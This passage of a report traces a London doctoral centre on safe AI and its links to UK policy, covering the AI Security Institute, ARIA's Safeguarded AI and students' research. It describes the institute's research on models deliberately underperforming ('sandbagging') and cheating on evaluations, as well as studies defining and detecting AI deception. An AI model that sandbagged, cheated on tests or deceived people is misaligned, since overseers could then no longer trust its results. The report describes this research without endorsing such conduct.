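Recruitment had therefore shrunk from 20 students to a handful, but the Centre remained active. It invited all five cohorts and the aligned students to its retreat in July 2024, and 52 came. Students who started four-year doctorates in 2023 would normally finish around autumn 2027. According to STAI CDT, the Centre ran a three-day workshop on AI safety in the communications sector in April 2026 and held its annual showcase for industry in June.

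Some of the students' recent research is about the social questions that Black's team wanted STaR-AI to cover. Muhammad Malik and his co-authors asked what farm workers think of fruit-picking robots, which companies tend to design around technology and business priorities. Another project looked at women's privacy concerns about using chatbots for sexual and reproductive health. Developers could use the findings to decide what a system's specification should include, although neither project needs a formal proof.

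### King's own STaR-AI programme

King's College London now uses the failed bid's name for its King's Prize Doctoral Programme in Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (STaR-AI), which it describes as building on STAI's success. By late 2026, STaR-AI was on the list of doctoral programmes with funded places for 2027/28, but STAI was not (King's College London).

King's does not give a start date, funder or number of places in its description of the programme. The word "Prize" suggests that the university pays at least part of the cost, since King's uses the same label for a programme on African creativity and says that it funds some scholarships itself. King's says its cohort programmes typically recruit five or more students a year for at least three years. An intake of five would be less than half the roughly 13 a year that STAI originally planned.

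The partners have changed too. Three of the nine people on the 2023 bid were from Imperial, but for the new programme King's lists only its own departments of Informatics and Digital Humanities and its law school. This may have more to do with money than ideas, because a university has little reason to pay for another's students. The change separates the new programme from Imperial's verification researchers, who supervised some of STAI's most technical work.

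STAI CDT still makes the case for symbolic AI on its website, and Black's team gave that case a full paragraph in 2023, but King's doesn't mention symbolic AI in its description of the new programme. The programme is open to people from many disciplines, and its possible projects include the effects of AI on work and better ways for people and AI to collaborate. King's may have left symbolic AI out only because the description is short and most of those applicants wouldn't know the term. Supervisors in Informatics could still offer projects on it. The closest the description comes to the old argument is an example of a technical project, "new verification techniques for certifying AI system safety", which could equally mean proofs about neural networks, like those in Patrick Henriksen's thesis.

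## 2023 to 2026: the AI Security Institute and the Centre's influence on UK policy

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a few days after UKRI turned down the STaR-AI bid. Governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discussed the risks of AI, especially frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Seoul and Paris hosted the next two summits, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Also in November 2023, the government set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

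The emphasis on frontier AI left out much of what the Centre studied. In King's College London's *Expectations for the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Carmine Ventre, director of the King's Institute for AI, hoped the summit would also consider "narrow AI", which does one specific task. Ventre thought people had not yet worked out how far they could trust such systems.

STAI CDT later published comments on the summit from Elizabeth Black, her deputy Alessandra Russo, the supervisor Sanjay Modgil and the student Lennart Wachowiak. They mainly discussed regulation, safety and trust, and the need to hear from many disciplines and under-represented groups. The comments don't show whether anyone in government acted on them.

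### Two ideas of safety

*Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2025, describes how its researchers start from the harm a model might do, work out which abilities an attacker would need from it, and then test whether it has them. They had built more than 80 automated tests for cyberattack abilities alone. Experts also probe the models by hand, because automated tests often underestimate what a model can do. Other researchers attack the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing those abilities.

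A team using AISI's approach would test whether the office robot could open a locked door, and then whether a stranger could talk it into doing so, rather than try to prove that it never enters an occupied room. The team wouldn't need a full specification of good behaviour, which is a great advantage with a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes.

The disadvantage is that tests cover only a sample of cases. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. The real rate could be much higher because attackers choose their prompts deliberately. Dalrymple (2024) makes a similar objection in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme on mathematical guarantees, and adds that users can build a model into other software in ways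 that nobody tested.

AISI's researchers know that testing has limits. They study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and in July 2026 they reported cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. They also draft safety cases, the structured arguments that York's doctoral centre works on. One draft argues that a company could use an AI agent internally without it leaking sensitive information. The argument assumes that testers found the full extent of the agent's ability to steal data, and that the controls work as well in use as in testing.

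AISI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, comes closest to the Centre's interest in proof. The team looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has converged (roughly, settled on a stable solution). Researchers then need experiments to show that training did converge. Patrick Henriksen's proofs at the Centre were about networks that had already been trained, so they didn't depend on training having converged, but they covered much simpler properties than honesty.

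The team draws on complexity theory and game theory, and its agenda doesn't mention symbolic AI. Work on proofs is also a small part of what AISI does. Up to October 2026, most of its published updates were about evaluations, attacks on models and safeguards.

Even if AISI adopted the Centre's standard of safety, it couldn't make companies meet it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, points out that AISI has no power to make companies disclose information, change a model or delay its release.

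### Grants to King's researchers

The clearest link between the Centre and AISI is research funding. In April 2025, AISI announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for work on systemic safety, which concerns AI's effects on infrastructure and society. More than 300 teams had applied. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the assessment, and AISI made the final choice, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*.

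King's researchers led two of the projects. Yali Du, a STAI supervisor, won a grant to study how groups of AI agents cooperate. Caitlin Bentley, a co-director of STAI, won a grant with two marine robotics companies, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics, to develop the skills people need to work safely with AI-controlled machines. Imperial also had a project on keeping data confidential while an AI model processes it, but neither of the project's leaders was among the Centre's directors or on the STaR-AI bid.

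These grants show that AISI valued the work of people at the Centre. But the two grants total at most £400,000, and neither project was about proving a system correct.

Du hired Richard Willis, a STAI student, as a postdoctoral researcher starting in June 2025. In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), Willis gave the example of an AI assistant booking a doctor's appointment, which could take the earliest slot for its user or leave it for someone who might be more seriously ill. He worried that competition would push companies to build assistants that always put their users first.

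*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of conflict with three simple games. The paper credits an EPSRC grant and doesn't name AISI. It very probably came from the same project, since EPSRC helped to run AISI's scheme and the paper comes with the set of tests that Willis had said the project would produce.

In the first game, each player can keep one unit of money or contribute it to a public fund. The game doubles the fund and divides it equally among all the players. If four players all contribute, each gets 2 units, and if nobody does, each has 1. But if only one player keeps their unit, that player gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5. Each player therefore does better by not contributing, although everyone does better if they all contribute than if nobody does.

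In the second game, the players can prevent a disaster if at least half of them contribute. In the third, they harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, which grows back unless too many of them take too much.

Willis and his colleagues used small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They told each model to be either collective (for instance, "altruistic") or selfish (for instance, "opportunistic"). The model described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a computer program, which played the game for 20 rounds. Altogether the models wrote 9,216 programs.

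The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of others who were doing better, but not their exact programs. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 simulations. On the welfare scale, 0% is the lowest total reward possible in the game and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
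|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish users took over in the large groups, and nearly everyone ended up worse off. Willis and his colleagues think small groups did better because some of them happened to contain only collective users, who earned a lot and were then copied. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will contain no selfish users, but almost no groups of 64 will.

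When told to be selfish, Google's model wrote programs that still cooperated enough in the public fund game to keep welfare fairly high, while OpenAI's model wrote programs that brought welfare close to the minimum.

The method has something in common with the Centre's argument for explicit models, because developers can read a program and reject it before anyone uses it. In a shorter game with four players, the researchers also ran each program against all 5,461 possible histories of how many opponents had cooperated. This is like checking all eight cases for the office robot, but the researchers measured how often the programs cooperated rather than checking them against a specification.

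However, an assistant that books appointments might decide afresh each time rather than follow a fixed program. The players also couldn't communicate or build reputations, both of which help people cooperate. The results are a good reason to test AI assistants in groups, but they don't predict how often real assistants will behave badly.

AISI's larger grant scheme, the Alignment Project, has no clear link to the Centre. It awarded its first 60 grants in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the projects, none of them from King's or Imperial, but does not describe the other 57. Two of the scheme's advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise its search for "provable guarantees" of alignment. By August 2026, the scheme was closed to applications and a similar round that year was unlikely.

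There is no clear link through staff either. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford as places its senior staff came from. Some of the Centre's graduates could still be among its other staff.

### Research on deception and goals

Some STAI students worked outside AISI on the risks of advanced AI. Francis Rhys Ward, who joined in 2020, studied deception with his Imperial colleagues Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind co-authored some of their papers.

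Ward uses a structural causal game, a diagram of what each agent knows, what it can do, what it wants and how these affect one another. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates his definition of deception with a war game. A weak army defends its position to make the enemy think it is strong and decide not to attack. This is deception because the enemy believes something false, the army intends the decision that follows from that belief, and the army doesn't share the belief.

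The definition depends only on how the agents behave, including how they would behave in other circumstances, so researchers could apply it to a neural network without understanding its weights. It also separates deception from an honest mistake, which a test that only counts false statements can't do. But someone has to draw the right diagram first, and this is much harder for a chatbot talking to the public than for two armies with two choices each.

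Matt MacDermott, who joined the Centre in 2021, worked with Ward on a definition of intention. He then wrote *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) with Belardinelli, Everitt and James Fox. The paper builds on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps someone predict what it does.

Suppose the office robot reaches a fork in a corridor, and its assigned room is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the robot always turns towards the room, the assumption that it wants to get there predicts every turn, and the robot scores 1 bit on MacDermott's measure. If it turns at random, the assumption doesn't help predict its turns, and the robot scores 0. If it turns towards the room 80% of the time, it scores about 0.28 bits.

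A measure like this could help researchers notice that a system is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. But a high score doesn't show that the goal is harmful, and researchers need extra methods when they don't know which goal to test for.

Both students' work is partly symbolic. The diagrams are explicit models that a person can read, and Ward represents beliefs as logical statements about the diagrams' variables. The students hoped to use these models to analyse data-driven AI, mostly neural networks, and did not propose replacing it.

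At least one later paper on the subject, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), cites MacDermott's measure. AISI also studies deception and honesty, but its research agenda doesn't cite either student.

### Signs of influence on policy

Signs that the Centre influenced UK policy might include official documents citing its work, policymakers adopting its ideas, or its students and staff taking jobs where they could apply those ideas.

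No known government or parliamentary document cites the Centre as a reason for a policy. Staff at King's and Imperial may well have given evidence to parliamentary inquiries, but that would count as influence by the Centre only if the evidence drew on its work and a committee then used it.

Official descriptions of AI safety overlap with the Centre's. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes that technical work has usually aimed at systems that are reliable, secure and "behave as instructed". This is close to the Centre's idea of correct behaviour, but it is also a common aim across engineering. The government's definition, the "prevention and mitigation of harms", is broader and doesn't require a specification.

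Recent parliamentary proposals are mainly about powers over companies. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in how the UK deals with AI risks. The missing measures included a legal right to access models, a requirement for companies to report incidents, a power to stop a dangerous system, and independent verification of safety claims. A mathematical proof could verify such a claim, but so could outside testing or an audit.

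The evidence about people is better, though most of them held short placements. Mackenzie Jorgensen, who studied the fairness of machine learning at the Centre, interned for six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on the use of data and AI. STAI CDT reports that Israel Mason-Williams, an aligned student, won a Talos Fellowship in 2025, but that programme prepares people for careers in European policy.

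Madeleine Waller, who had reviewed the Turing Institute's workbooks on AI ethics, took part in an event with Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who once chaired a House of Lords committee on AI. At such events and on placements, students can explain research to policymakers. However, there is no sign that any particular decision changed as a result, and Jorgensen and Waller worked more on fairness and ethics than on formal verification.

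### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is the UK programme that most resembles the Centre's founding idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, launched it in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Dalrymple wanted to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world, so that the system could act only within limits that had been proved safe.

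The gatekeeper needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines what must not happen there. An AI system then searches for a proof that the probability of breaking the specification is low enough. Finally, a verifier checks the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. The verifier can be a fairly simple program, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

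For the office robot, the world model would include the people in the building and the camera's mistakes. The specification might be that the robot has less than a 1% chance of ever going in over 500 visits to rooms that are assigned, open and occupied. If the mistakes are independent, the robot can wrongly enter on no more than about one visit in 50,000. A camera that misses one occupied room in 50 is far too unreliable for that, so no valid proof exists and the gatekeeper would keep the robot out of service, whereas the simple proof about the robot's rule would have let it run.

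The main objection is that nobody can formally define what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Dalrymple replied that experts could do this for limited uses, such as balancing an electricity grid, if they had better tools. AI systems would help them write the world model, and teams of people would check it.

This is a reasonable reply for a power grid, which engineers already model in detail. It is weaker where people behave unpredictably. Someone would also have to keep the world model up to date, as with a safety case.

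ARIA has since narrowed the programme. It had planned to fund one team to develop the machine learning needed for the gatekeeper, but it stopped the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) quotes Dalrymple as expecting that frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools for checking systems and on their use in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It was still offering funding in September 2026.

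The programme, like the Centre, favours explicit models that people can inspect and computers can reason about. But Dalrymple rejected the older symbolic approach, in which people write down all the necessary concepts by hand, because the world is too complex. Frontier AI would do much of the writing instead, which was hardly possible when the Centre began.

No known document traces Safeguarded AI to the Centre. Dalrymple says it grew out of ARIA's own work on mathematics for safe AI and complements AISI's research. Formal verification was an established field long before either programme existed, so ARIA could easily have reached similar ideas without the Centre.
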